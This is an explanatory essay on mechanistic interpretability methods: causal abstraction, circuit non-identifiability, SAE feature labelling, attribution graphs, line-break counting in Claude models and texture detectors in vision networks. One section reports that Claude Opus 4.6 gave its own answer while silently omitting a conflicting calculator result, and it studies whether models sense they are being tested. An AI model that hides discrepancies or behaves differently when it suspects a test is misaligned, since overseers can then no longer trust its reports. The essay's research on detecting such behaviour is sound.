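If this holds for every variable, and for swaps of several variables at once, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that agree. This case is small enough that we can check all 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of inputs for B₁, and they all agree, because h₁ + h₂ is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it doesn't.

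These tests can reject hypotheses that fit the network's behaviour perfectly. An algorithm that compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, and checks whether the results agree, gives the right answer for all 16 inputs. But the inputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both set all four hidden activations to zero, although x₁ = x₃ only in the second. The hidden layer therefore doesn't encode whether x₁ = x₃.

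### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* instead uses swaps that should leave the output unchanged. If B₁ is all that matters about h₁ and h₂, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are interchangeable. The method replaces activations throughout the network with their values on randomly chosen inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis, then checks whether the network still behaves as before.

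Researchers often judge whether scrubbing preserves a network's behavior by the average loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports that wrong hypotheses can pass this test, based on artificial examples with known answers. Suppose the losses on two inputs are 1 and 3, and scrubbing changes them to 3 and 1. The average is still 2, although the network now behaves differently on both inputs. Comparing the outputs input by input would reveal the change.

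### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether such criteria ever leave just one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it, and the paper applies this idea to interpretations. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could list all its possible circuits.

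The researchers first followed the usual order in circuit research, finding a part of the network that does the job and then interpreting it. Of all the subnetworks, 85 computed XOR perfectly after the researchers deleted the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to read every neuron in each subnetwork as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of about 536 per subnetwork.

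Next, the researchers started from algorithms and looked for activations that matched them. XOR can be written as many formulas, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a", and they counted 56 that would fit in a network of this depth. They tested two, and both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 places.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one way to match an algorithm to the activations. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

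These totals overstate the disagreement about meaning, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. XOR is also an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise. An interpretation of a neuron therefore has to agree with very few cases, whereas interpreting a neuron as a curve detector has to fit millions of photographs. Still, the second method found two different algorithms that passed every swap, so perfect causal agreement doesn't guarantee a single interpretation. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

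Yavuz found a milder version in language models by testing all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. Two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to make the model favour the intermediate answer in 3 of 10 riddles for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. This makes it ambiguous which neurons represent the intermediate answer, but perhaps not what their activations mean, since both subsets may carry the same information.

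### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

In the Boolean example, B₁ corresponded to two neurons. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers convert a layer's activations h into new coordinates φ(h), swap some of those coordinates, and convert back. The map φ has to be reversible. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the pairs puzzle, no group of neurons matched the algorithm's variables, but the algorithm fitted once the layer's coordinates were rotated.

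The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions, any network that solves a task fits any algorithm for that task. The two most important conditions are that every layer retains enough information to distinguish all inputs, and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any possible output.

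The reason is roughly that if a layer still distinguishes all inputs, a complicated enough φ can identify the network's input and calculate the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, φ in reverse can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. This is not possible for the hidden layer in the Boolean example because the layer loses information, and no map can recover whether x₁ = x₃ from four zeros.

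Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, and on the pairs puzzle a flexible one reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a network with random weights. They then tested language models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm for this task has one variable, which records the order of the names. The algorithm fitted models with random weights perfectly, although these models couldn't do the task at all.

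The maps didn't fit every algorithm tested. For the pairs puzzle, an algorithm that copies the first object and computes the rest in one step stayed at about 50%, which the researchers attribute to a map that was too small. Still, the results for random networks show that a high score with a flexible map is very weak evidence about the network.

### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues used rotations on the sentences about names, the fit improved during training roughly as the model learned the task, as would be expected if it reflected a real property of the model. Linear maps also make sense because each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, so the layer can easily use any variable that a weighted sum can extract.

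Linearity is still an assumption about how networks store information. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. A linear map can also perform part of the task itself, since its score sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy.

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask which changes of coordinates preserve causal abstractions. Suppose two variables x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and we replace them with y₁, which is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise, and y₂ = x₂. We can still recover x₁ and x₂ from the new coordinates. But setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, so we can no longer set x₁ by giving one coordinate a fixed value. They prove that if each concept has its own block of coordinates, reversible changes within the blocks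 and reorderings of the coordinates preserve every causal abstraction built on the blocks, while any other change breaks at least one.

If "ten detectors" and "one loop" are two sets of coordinates for the same block in layer 3b, swapping the whole block can't distinguish between them, but swapping a single neuron might. The theorem also assumes a division into blocks, so researchers can't use it to choose which blocks to use.

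### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep a permissive definition of implementing an algorithm, but they reply that an implementation in this sense need not explain much. We usually want to know what the network will do on new inputs, rather than explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. If a child solves the pairs puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows. A map tailored to the original inputs gives no reason to expect success on new ones.

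Sutter and colleagues found the same weakness in their own maps. The maps generalized to new sentences with familiar names, but interchange intervention accuracy was low when the names had not appeared in training. A test is therefore demanding only if its cases differ in kind from the training cases, as sentences with unfamiliar names do.

Success on new cases isn't enough either. Zeroing Yavuz's 12 nearly constant neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 24% on ten new questions about capitals, but the neurons showed no sign of carrying anything specific to a question.

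### Requiring the parts to compose

Interchange interventions usually compare only final outputs, so an interpretation can pass even if its intermediate steps are wrong. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a stricter standard. They divide the network and the interpretation into the same number of steps. A function α translates activations into the interpretation's symbols, and another, γ, translates symbols back into activations. Their four axioms compare the two step by step:

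| | One step alone | All steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values | Starting from the network's real activations, the interpretation's step gives the right symbols | Starting from the input, the interpretation gives the right symbols |
| Final output | Replacing one step of the network leaves its output unchanged | Replacing all the steps so far leaves its output unchanged |

Each condition must hold for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, which researchers can estimate from a sample. The right-hand column is necessary because small errors can compound from step to step, as they can when researchers read weights layer by layer, so with enough steps, good results for each step guarantee nothing about the whole. Palumbo and colleagues note that a well-known study of a modular addition network tested the steps separately but not in combination.

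Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to that network and to a small transformer they had trained on logic puzzles with ten clauses and five true-or-false variables. The transformer first converts the puzzle into a list of clauses, then effectively tries combinations of values for the variables. The axioms are a good check on interpretations like this one, but Palumbo and colleagues consider them necessary and possibly not sufficient. The four axioms also don't limit how complicated α and γ may be, so the problem of flexible maps remains.

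Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an interpretation without describing the algorithm either one uses. They create variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether activations are more similar among variants of the same network than between variants of different networks. If the two networks work in the same way, the activations should be about as similar between networks as within each one.

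Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote the networks' algorithms themselves, four that sort the numbers and two that count them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting networks had an average similarity of 0.43 with one another and only 0.01 with the counting networks. Such a comparison can support applying a small model's interpretation to a large model, but someone still has to find that interpretation and show that it is right for the small model.

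### What constrains the curve interpretation

The evidence for the curve detectors leaves less room for rival interpretations than these results might suggest. Cammarata and colleagues measured the activation of neuron 3b:379 directly, without a trained map that could itself have detected the curves. They also tested the neuron on drawn curves, the kind of new case that Geiger and colleagues ask for, and it passed, apart from the wisps in its heatmap.

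The weights constrain an interpretation in a way that swaps don't. Two of Méloux and colleagues' interpretations could assign different gates to the same neuron as long as both fitted its activations. An interpretation of a curve detector also has to account for the arcs of weights leading into the neuron and how later neurons use it. The hand-written curve circuit partly meets the criteria in the right-hand column of Palumbo and colleagues' table, because it tested all five layers together.

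None of Olah and colleagues' seven arguments involves swapping activations inside the network, which would strengthen the claim about how the network uses them. For example, a researcher could cover the top of a circle in a photograph, then set the arch detectors there to the activations they have for the uncovered photograph. If the circle detector relies on these arch detectors as its weights suggest, its activation should partly return to its original level.

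Even a perfect result would not determine what the variable stands for. In the Boolean example, every swap gives the same result whether x₃ and x₄ stand for facial expressions or for the directions of two arrows. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and derive the meaning of B₂ from those. For a curve detector, the input is a grid of pixels, so the swaps would support "curved line in the image" and "curved edge of an object" equally well.

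## Does the method carry over from images to text?

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an integer. Researchers therefore know a language model's input as exactly as they know InceptionV1's pixels. But they usually can't vary it as precisely, because most of the properties that interest them have no exact definition.

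Suppose a researcher suspects that a feature represents deception and compares its responses to "the seller hid the crack" and "the seller showed us the crack". A deception feature would respond only to the first sentence, but so would a feature for secrets or for the word "hid". The researcher could try "the seller told us the wall was new", which contains no telltale word, but whether that is deceptive depends on whether the wall was new. People have to judge whether a passage is deceptive, and they may disagree, whereas the radius of a drawn arc is not a matter of opinion. Wording also can't be varied smoothly the way an arc's orientation can, because no sentence lies halfway between "hid" and "showed".

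For most language model features, researchers start with existing passages that activate the feature and look for a concept the passages share. Researchers can precisely vary a few properties of text, such as the numbers in an addition problem or the length of a line, and the studies most like the curve work are about these properties.

### Labels from top-activating passages

Researchers follow three standard steps to label a feature. First, they collect passages that strongly activate it. A language model then reads those passages and writes a short description, such as "mentions of watermelon". Finally, a second model receives only the description and some unseen passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature. If it is right about 18 of 20 passages, the description might score 0.9. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) trace this method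 to work on neurons by Bills and colleagues in 2023.

The score can show that a description is wrong, but the result depends on where the passages come from. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported what they called an interpretability illusion in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in one dataset often had an obvious theme, but the same neuron's top sentences in another dataset had a different theme. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of text, so a researcher who used just one would have found a clear label with little reason to doubt it. The clocks among the top photographs for 3b:379 created a similar risk of a misleading label, which the drawn arcs reduced.

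In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent mistake of their own, made while studying how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. Based on passages from ordinary text, they thought one feature represented sums that end in 5. They then plotted the feature's activity on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that it responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Other features respond to other ways of reaching a final 5, such as 7 + 8. They could correct the label because arithmetic has a complete set of test cases, and they expect such errors to be much worse for concepts like refusal, which has many subtle variations.

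### Passages that a feature misses

A high score also doesn't show that a feature responds to everything its description covers. Randomly chosen passages rarely mention watermelons, so the description "mentions of watermelon" can predict activations well even if the feature fails to activate on half of the passages about watermelons. Tian and colleagues therefore measured sensitivity, the probability that a feature activates on passages similar to those known to activate it.

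They gave a language model 15 passages that activated each feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated it. They didn't give the model a description of the feature, so a bad description couldn't lower the result. In their main test, they sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million directions, trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Of the 2,061 features suitable for the test, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among these apparently well-understood features, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

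The generated passages might have been poor imitations, so people compared them with the originals without knowing which kind they were seeing. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. Poor imitation therefore explains little of the low sensitivity.

About 6% of well-scored features missed at least half of their apparent targets, which is a modest problem. But the test excluded rare features and those that stopped responding when the researchers shortened the passages, so the result may not hold for them. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 for a million directions, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for 65,000. This may be because narrow features activate in place of broader ones. For example, a "mathematics" feature may not activate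 on a passage about algebra because the SAE has a separate algebra feature. The label "mathematics" would then correctly describe every passage that activates the feature, but it would wrongly imply that no other passage is about mathematics.

### What triggers a feature and what the feature does

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, distinguishes two kinds of description. An input-oriented description predicts what activates a feature, while an output-oriented one predicts how the feature changes the model's output. For the addition feature, the first would be "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and the second would be "makes answers ending in 5 more likely". The original label fairly described the feature's effect, but Ameisen and colleagues had used it to describe what the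 feature detected.

The survey also grades the evidence for a description. A label that rests only on selected top passages has weak support. Correctly predicting which unseen passages will and won't activate the feature provides moderate support. Stronger support requires testing passages that nearly fit the description but shouldn't activate the feature, and checking that the description doesn't fit similar features equally well. By this standard, the usual automated score provides moderate evidence at best. The angles that Cammarata and colleagues drew for 3b:379 provide the stronger kind of evidence because they nearly fit the description of a curve.

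Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite experiments in which features from networks with random weights scored about as well as those from trained networks in several settings. Features can therefore score well on average without reflecting anything the network learned.

Testing a description of a feature's effect requires interventions, and their results can depend on the prompt's wording as much as labels depend on the dataset. In one study in the survey, intervening on a sentiment circuit improved a model's classification of film reviews by 37.19 points with one prompt template and by 2.96 points with another. In another study, researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. SAE features scored 42.3 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while directions calculated directly from the activations scored 84.5. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain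 the whole gap, but a feature that activates on French text is evidently not always the best way to make a model produce French.

### Attribution graphs

Labels for single features leave out how the features affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs to show this for one prompt at a time. The layers of a language model have two main parts: attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token's information separately. Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rewrites a set of activations, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. If xˡ is the input at layer l, the features at that layer are

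aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

where a JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Features from layer l and all earlier layers then add up to a prediction of that layer's MLP output:

ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} aᵏ

The replacement model is the original model with these substitutes in place of its MLPs. For a small 18-layer model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest cases didn't raise the figure.

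To study a particular prompt, the researchers make three changes. They add whatever the transcoder got wrong as separate error terms, so that the replacement's output matches the original's exactly. This match is guaranteed, so it provides no evidence that the features are right. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the factors that rescale activations between layers. With these fixed, a feature's pre-activation is a simple sum, and the contribution of feature s to feature t is

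A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

This is the same product of activation and weight that Cammarata and colleagues used to find which part of a clock activated 3b:379. A graph can have millions of such connections, so the researchers prune it and then group similar features by hand. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers labelled and grouped the features before testing the graph on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened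 the "Texas" features but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento".

The answer "Sacramento" is the most convincing of these results because the procedure does not guarantee that the output will match the graph. Some of the agreement between features is automatic, since the procedure fixes the activations in the layers up to the intervention and effects there have to match. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues measured how much removing one feature affected another, and compared this with the strength of the link between the two in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes to the replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity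 of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small part of what the model did.

One reason the method fails is that it freezes attention, meaning it takes the model's attention patterns as given. In one example, the model correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to features for tokens that follow "(B)", but it didn't show how the model found the right option, because that step happened in the attention patterns.

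An attribution graph also describes a single prompt. Researchers can read the transcoder's weights without a prompt, but interference weights hide many of the useful ones. Attribution graphs are therefore more like the attribution pictures for single photographs than the arcs of weights in InceptionV1, which apply to every image.

### Counting the characters in a line

The text study most like the work on curves is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Many documents have lines of limited width, so a model continuing one has to predict when a new line begins. People can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only integers, which don't directly give the number of characters in each token.

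In the main example, each line is limited to 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten more, counting the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits on the current line.

The model first counts the characters since the previous line break. The list of numbers it looks up for each token encodes the token's length. Attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, then estimate the count. Each head attends to the line break for the first s tokens after it, then gradually shifts its attention to the r most recent tokens. The average token has about four characters. With invented values of s = 5 and r = 10, a head would contribute an estimate of 5 × 4 = 20 characters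 while it attends to the line break, and 15 × 4 = 60 once the break is out of range. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The model adds together the estimates from heads with different ranges. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variance in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

The result looks much like the curve family. Ten features each respond to a range of counts, and as the line of text grows, each feature's activation falls while the next one's rises. Together they trace a curved line through the activations, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features directly to curve detectors. They also treat the ten features and the curved line as two descriptions of the same thing, as Fel and colleagues did for orientation.

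The model must then compare the count with the width of the line, which it stores at the line-break tokens. A simplified version shows how one attention head can do this. Place a count i at the angle iθ on a circle, and a width k at the angle kθ. If the head rotates the count forward by ε steps, the dot product of the two is

cos((i + ε − k)θ)

The head attends most strongly to the line break when k − i = ε, that is, when ε characters remain, whatever the line's width. In the real model, matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 before this step. Afterwards, pairs with the right offset have a similarity close to 1.

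One such head can't measure the distance on its own. With ε = 5, the formula gives the same value for two characters remaining as for eight. One of the model's heads likewise can't distinguish 5 from 17. The model combines several heads with different offsets, which together distinguish all the distances that matter.

Finally, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the word it is about to predict. It stores these two numbers in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time. In the example, 8 characters remain and the word needs 10, so the model predicts a new line.

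The researchers could test this account with exact inputs. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths of 15, 20 and so on up to 150 characters, so that they knew the count at every token. Removing the six dimensions from the model's activations greatly worsened its predictions of line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. They also changed the count directly. If a is the activation at the end of the example and μ_c is the average activation at count c, they replaced a with

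a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

and the model started a new line or continued the old one according to the new count.

The researchers also used the account to find inputs that would mislead the model. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@" as well as to line breaks, because "@@" marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the example without changing the line's length disrupted the prediction of a new line, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 other two-character insertions had a moderate effect, and the few that had a strong effect were mostly code symbols or separators. Testing only counts and widths would not have revealed this weakness.

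The controlled, artificial text was important even before these tests. The researchers had found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but couldn't tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. The features' roles became clear only on the artificial text. An earlier attempt without any features had gone badly because the researchers didn't yet know that the count and the width were separate variables. So they used the features to work out what to look for, then identified it with the artificial text. Gurnee and colleagues still don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

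T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curved paths in several publicly available models. GPT-2-XL predicted 19.7% of line breaks correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%, so size alone didn't determine success. The automatic descriptions of the relevant features often sounded plausible but didn't identify their role in counting. The evidence is weaker than the original study's because T-Tech made no interventions and wrapped every line at 150 characters, so a feature for "100 characters so far" can't be distinguished from one for "50 characters left".

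### Describing an activation in sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced short labels with whole paragraphs. One copy of a language model receives an activation h and writes a text z about it. A second copy receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the activation. The researchers train both to reduce the error

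‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

If the text leaves out something important, the second copy should recover the activations less accurately. For three Anthropic models, it eventually recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations from the texts.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers also used tasks with known answers. Accuracy on these tasks improved during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification task, it rose from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6, a later and larger model than Haiku.

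The researchers also tested whether editing the text could change the model's output. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the text for an earlier activation mentioned rabbits. They changed the rabbits to mice, converted both versions of the text back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, they asked the model for an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text made odd answers more common. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme, because the edit didn't mention the answer it produced.

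The texts also contain many false statements about the passage the model was reading, and training didn't reduce their rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims were right more often when they described broad themes rather than details, and when they recurred over several tokens. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. A low reconstruction error supports the text as a whole, but the text can still contain false details because they add little to the error.

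The same study illustrates the difficulty with deception. Opus 4.6 had worked out that a sum came to 491, but a calculator that the researchers had rigged returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts referred to deception at the token where it gave this answer, but not before. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph confirmed that the model had calculated 491 in advance and relied on it, but no comparable test confirmed their conclusion about deception.

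Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied another property that is hard to define, whether a model "believes" that it is being tested. They changed inputs in ways that should make the belief more or less likely. When they made artificial scenarios more realistic, fewer of the texts mentioned testing, as expected. This resembles rotating a curve, although the researchers could predict only the direction of the change and not its size. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. In those two cases, the texts may have reflected the topic of the conversation rather than a belief that the model was being tested.

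### How many of the seven arguments survive?

How much of the case for curve detectors has an equivalent in text depends on the property. The character count is nearly as good a subject as a curve, while deception is much worse:

| Argument for curve detectors | Character count | A concept such as deception |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent |
| Dataset examples | Yes, but too vague alone | Yes, but labels can change with the dataset |
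| Synthetic examples | Yes, with exact counts | Partly; people must judge each passage |
| Joint tuning | Yes, as the line grows | No agreed scale to vary |
| Feature implementation | Mostly, from token lengths upward | Partly, for one prompt at a time |
| Feature use | Yes, including swaps | Partly, through interventions |
| Hand-built circuit | Not yet built | No |

Feature visualization depends on making small changes to the input, which is not possible with text because tokens are discrete. Researchers can instead have a language model write new passages, as Tian and colleagues did. But these passages imitate known examples, so they are unlikely to reveal that a feature also responds to something unexpected.

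The evidence for the character count is better than the evidence for curves in one respect, because Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count inside the model and observed the effect. No one has yet done this test on the curve detectors. But Gurnee and colleagues didn't rebuild the circuit by hand, although their description of the heads seems detailed enough for someone to try. A version built only to count characters would presumably ignore "@@".

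## How is an internal variable tied to the world rather than to the input?

A researcher can check the number of characters in a line by counting, because it is a property of the text. A vision network receives only pixels, but the boundary between two objects is part of the scene those pixels depict. A family of neurons in InceptionV1 shows how a network can get from pixels to object boundaries, and what a researcher has to know to follow that process.

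The family consists of fifteen neurons in layer 3a, which researchers call high-low frequency detectors. Each responds when one side of its receptive field contains fine texture (a high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (a low one). Photographs that strongly activate them include a microphone's mesh and a hummingbird's head feathers, both against blurry backgrounds. The researchers also drew patterns that were fine on one side and coarse on the other, and rotated them. As with the curve detectors, each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and the fifteen neurons together covered the full circle.

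Layer-by-layer reading of the weights shows how the network builds them. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the strongest inputs to every member of the family come from the same two groups of neurons in the layer below, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. A detector for fine texture on the left has positive weights from the fine group on the left and negative weights on the right. For the coarse group, the signs are reversed. If H and L are the responses of the two groups, the detector computes roughly

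z = (H_left − L_left) + (L_right − H_right)

Some invented numbers show what this formula picks out:

| Image | H left | L left | H right | L right | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bird, blurred background | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Brushed metal beside a glossy screen | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Two sharp, equally textured objects | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The detector misses the boundary between the two sharp objects. It also can't distinguish the bird from the brushed metal. In practice, an MP3 player's metal finish next to its screen activates these neurons, and so does the text of a watermark. The article therefore says that these neurons are not the same as boundary detectors.

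The next layer, 3b, nevertheless uses high-low frequency detectors mainly to find boundaries. Of the 20 neurons in 3b with the largest total weights from these detectors, eight help detect some kind of boundary. Their response mostly doesn't depend on which side is fine and which is coarse, and they combine the signal with others, such as edges and colour contrasts. Some neurons also have strong negative weights from the detectors, so a change of texture lowers their response to an object that should be continuous.

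A change in texture can be evidence of a boundary because a camera focuses at one distance. When it focuses on a nearby object, the background is often blurred, so the object's outline coincides with a change from fine to coarse texture. The weights let us work out which pixels activate the neuron, but not how lenses and distances produced those pixels. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 85 of 100 strong activations fall on an object's boundary in portrait photographs, but only 10 of 100 do in scanned documents. The neuron is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the pictures were made. The claim that the neuron helps to detect boundaries therefore depends on a fact about photography as well as on the network.

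### Similar cells in mice

Some neuroscientists suggested to Olah and colleagues that brains might also contain high-low frequency detectors. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found cells that resemble them. The team showed awake mice 5,100 photographs, recorded the responses of thousands of neurons, and overnight trained a network to predict those responses. For each neuron, they used the network to construct 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but were each predicted to excite the neuron at least 85% as much as its single best image. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to the best image, so the predictions were fairly accurate.

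Many of the neurons had a two-part receptive field. One part required a fixed pattern, while the other responded to almost any piece of a preferred texture. In about three quarters of the neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part.

Ding and colleagues then used photographs of birds in which people had marked the bird's outline. For about half the neurons, the line between the two parts of the receptive field matched the outline better in the crops that most excited the neuron than in random crops, and for about 5% it matched worse. To find out why, they replaced the birds and backgrounds with stripes of different widths and angles. They found that 99.1% of the neurons preferred a crop that contained a boundary. But the two parts of the receptive field lined up with the fine and coarse stripes, whether the fine stripes filled the bird or the background.

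The stripes are good evidence that these cells respond to texture rather than to objects themselves. But the researchers ran the boundary tests on the trained network, not on the mice. The resemblance to InceptionV1's detectors is also only partial, because nothing in the account of those detectors corresponds to the fixed pattern. Mice don't normally look at photographs, so if the cells help a mouse find the edges of things, something about its surroundings or its eyes has to make texture change at those edges. The experiments don't establish what does this.

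### Dog heads and dog fur

A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might detect dogs or a texture that usually comes with them, such as fur, and photographs of dogs alone aren't enough to determine which.

The weights provide some evidence of what a variable is tied to. InceptionV1 keeps the left-facing and right-facing pathways to its dog-head neuron separate over three layers. In these pathways, neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck for that orientation. Where the pathways join, the regions with positive weights extend in different directions for the two orientations, so that the snouts can meet at the same point. Detecting fur would require none of this structure, and Olah and colleagues point out that the network could easily have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some more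 direct connections from the parts of a head bypass the two pathways.

A direct test would separate the object from its texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, did this for the final answers of whole networks. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and asked people and networks to choose among 16 categories. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and InceptionV1 chose it 31.2% of the time.

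Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test behind this well-known result was unfair. The "textures" still contained colours and pieces of outlines, and they covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture to use. People answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

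Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also destroys small shapes, it kept only 28%. People also lost the most accuracy with the 6 by 6 grid, but they kept 76%. This suggests that the network relies mostly on local shapes, such as an ear or a paw.

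The researchers found that smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling on the finer grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore come from the unequal strength of the two treatments. The researchers also didn't test InceptionV1.

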